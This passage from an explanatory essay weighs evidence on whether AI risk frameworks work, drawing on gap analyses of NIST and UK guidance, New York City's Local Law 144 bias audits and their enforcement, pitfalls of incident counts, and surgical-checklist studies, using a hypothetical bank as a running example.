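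The effect of order was less predictable. When the researchers used only outlier removal and watermarking, the order of the two made no difference. But when they added certain third defences, the watermark survived much better if outlier removal came first.

These results come from one set of images and one small network, and the reported combinations include no fairness defence. The bank can't use them to predict which controls will conflict in its credit model, but they are a good reason to repeat every test, including those for bias and leakage, after adding any control that changes the training. The bank needs to test only the combination it intends to use, not all 64 that six optional controls allow.

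### Gaps on paper

A framework could fail because it leaves out important risks. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan et al., 2025) looks for such gaps in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator, and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. It identifies 136 concerns and reports that NIST's framework failed to address 69.23% of the risks identified, while the UK toolkit left 80% of high-risk concerns unresolved.

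These percentages look more exact than they are. A figure of 69.23% must come from 9 out of 13 or a multiple of it, such as 18 out of 26. If the total was 26, changing the verdict on two risks would move the result by almost eight points. The NIST figure describes identified risks in general, while the UK figure covers only high-risk concerns, so comparing them doesn't show which document is better.

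The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a gap. Madhavan and colleagues judged the documents, not the organisations that use them. NIST's framework deliberately leaves technical measures to its profiles and the user, so a reader who expects specific protections will find gaps almost everywhere. These gaps matter for a company that does only what the text mentions, but much less for a bank that already limits its assistant's access to records under another standard.

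### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a better test because it requires employers to publish information that outsiders can count. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

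The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. It divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The 0.625 for the bank's credit model is the same kind of ratio, calculated from approvals. The law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5 could publish that figure and comply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits. Only 18 employers, less than 5%, had posted one, as NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) also reported. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs.

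Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important one, or one that overrides other conclusions. An employer who says that a score is one of five equally important factors is exempt, and outsiders can hardly check this. Employers also have a reason to say it, because a poor ratio on their website could help someone sue them for discrimination.

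The state comptroller's office then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Its December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) mentions problems with how the city handled complaints, as well as inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. According to a vendor's guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

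The evidence from New York answers some questions better than others:

| Question | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did employers adopt the process? | 18 of 391 posted an audit | How many of the others used a tool that the law covers |
| Did they comply? | At least 17 potential problems at 32 companies | How many were violations |
| Did discrimination fall? | Neither the students nor the state auditors measured it | Whether any audit changed who got a job |

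Claims about adoption can easily be mistaken for claims about safety. In 2026, the comptroller criticised the city's management of its own AI systems, including its reliance on agencies to report their own tools. A spokesperson then told City & State (2026) that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That may reflect better reporting or more tools, but it doesn't show that the tools treat people better.

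### Why incident counts can mislead

Comparing incident counts from before and after an organisation adopts a framework can mislead, because a good framework also makes staff better at noticing incidents. Suppose the bank had 20 incidents a year and noticed three. After it adopts a framework, the true number falls to 12 and it notices ten. Its records would show more than three times as many incidents, although the true number had fallen by 40%.

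Comparing organisations that adopt a voluntary framework with those that don't has a different problem, because the adopters may have been more careful to begin with. A fairer test would introduce the same framework at similar organisations at different times, and have outsiders attack and audit all of them in the same way throughout. The auditors could then compare how many planted injections succeeded, or how large the gaps between groups were, without relying on incident reports.

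### Checklists and responsibility

Critics say that frameworks lead staff to complete checklists instead of looking for problems. New York's law partly supports this criticism, since an employer can comply with a very poor impact ratio. AIVSS scores can encourage the same behaviour. If the bank's policy were to fix anything rated "high", the easiest way to avoid that rating might be to describe a partial mitigation as a strong one.

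Medicine has better evidence on this question. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals introduced a short safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues reported in 2014 that the rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% at 101 Ontario hospitals, a change that could have been due to chance. Those hospitals had adopted surgical checklists around the time the province began requiring hospitals to report their use. The studies differed in other ways, but they suggest that a checklist's effect depends heavily on how people use it. Neither result transfers directly to machine learning, where an attacker can adapt to the checklist.

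Defenders of frameworks reply that a shared process makes failures visible and makes someone responsible for them. New York also supports this argument, even though its law may not have made biased hiring tools less common. The students could count missing audits only because the law required employers to post them, and the comptroller could criticise a particular department because the law had put it in charge.

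Visibility helps only if someone acts on it, and for two years the city rarely did. The reply is therefore strongest for frameworks that require a result outsiders can check and a named person who must respond to it. A bank can apply the same idea internally. If a named manager records a forecast in the bank's risk register that 1% of test injections will succeed next year, an auditor can later compare the forecast with the result.
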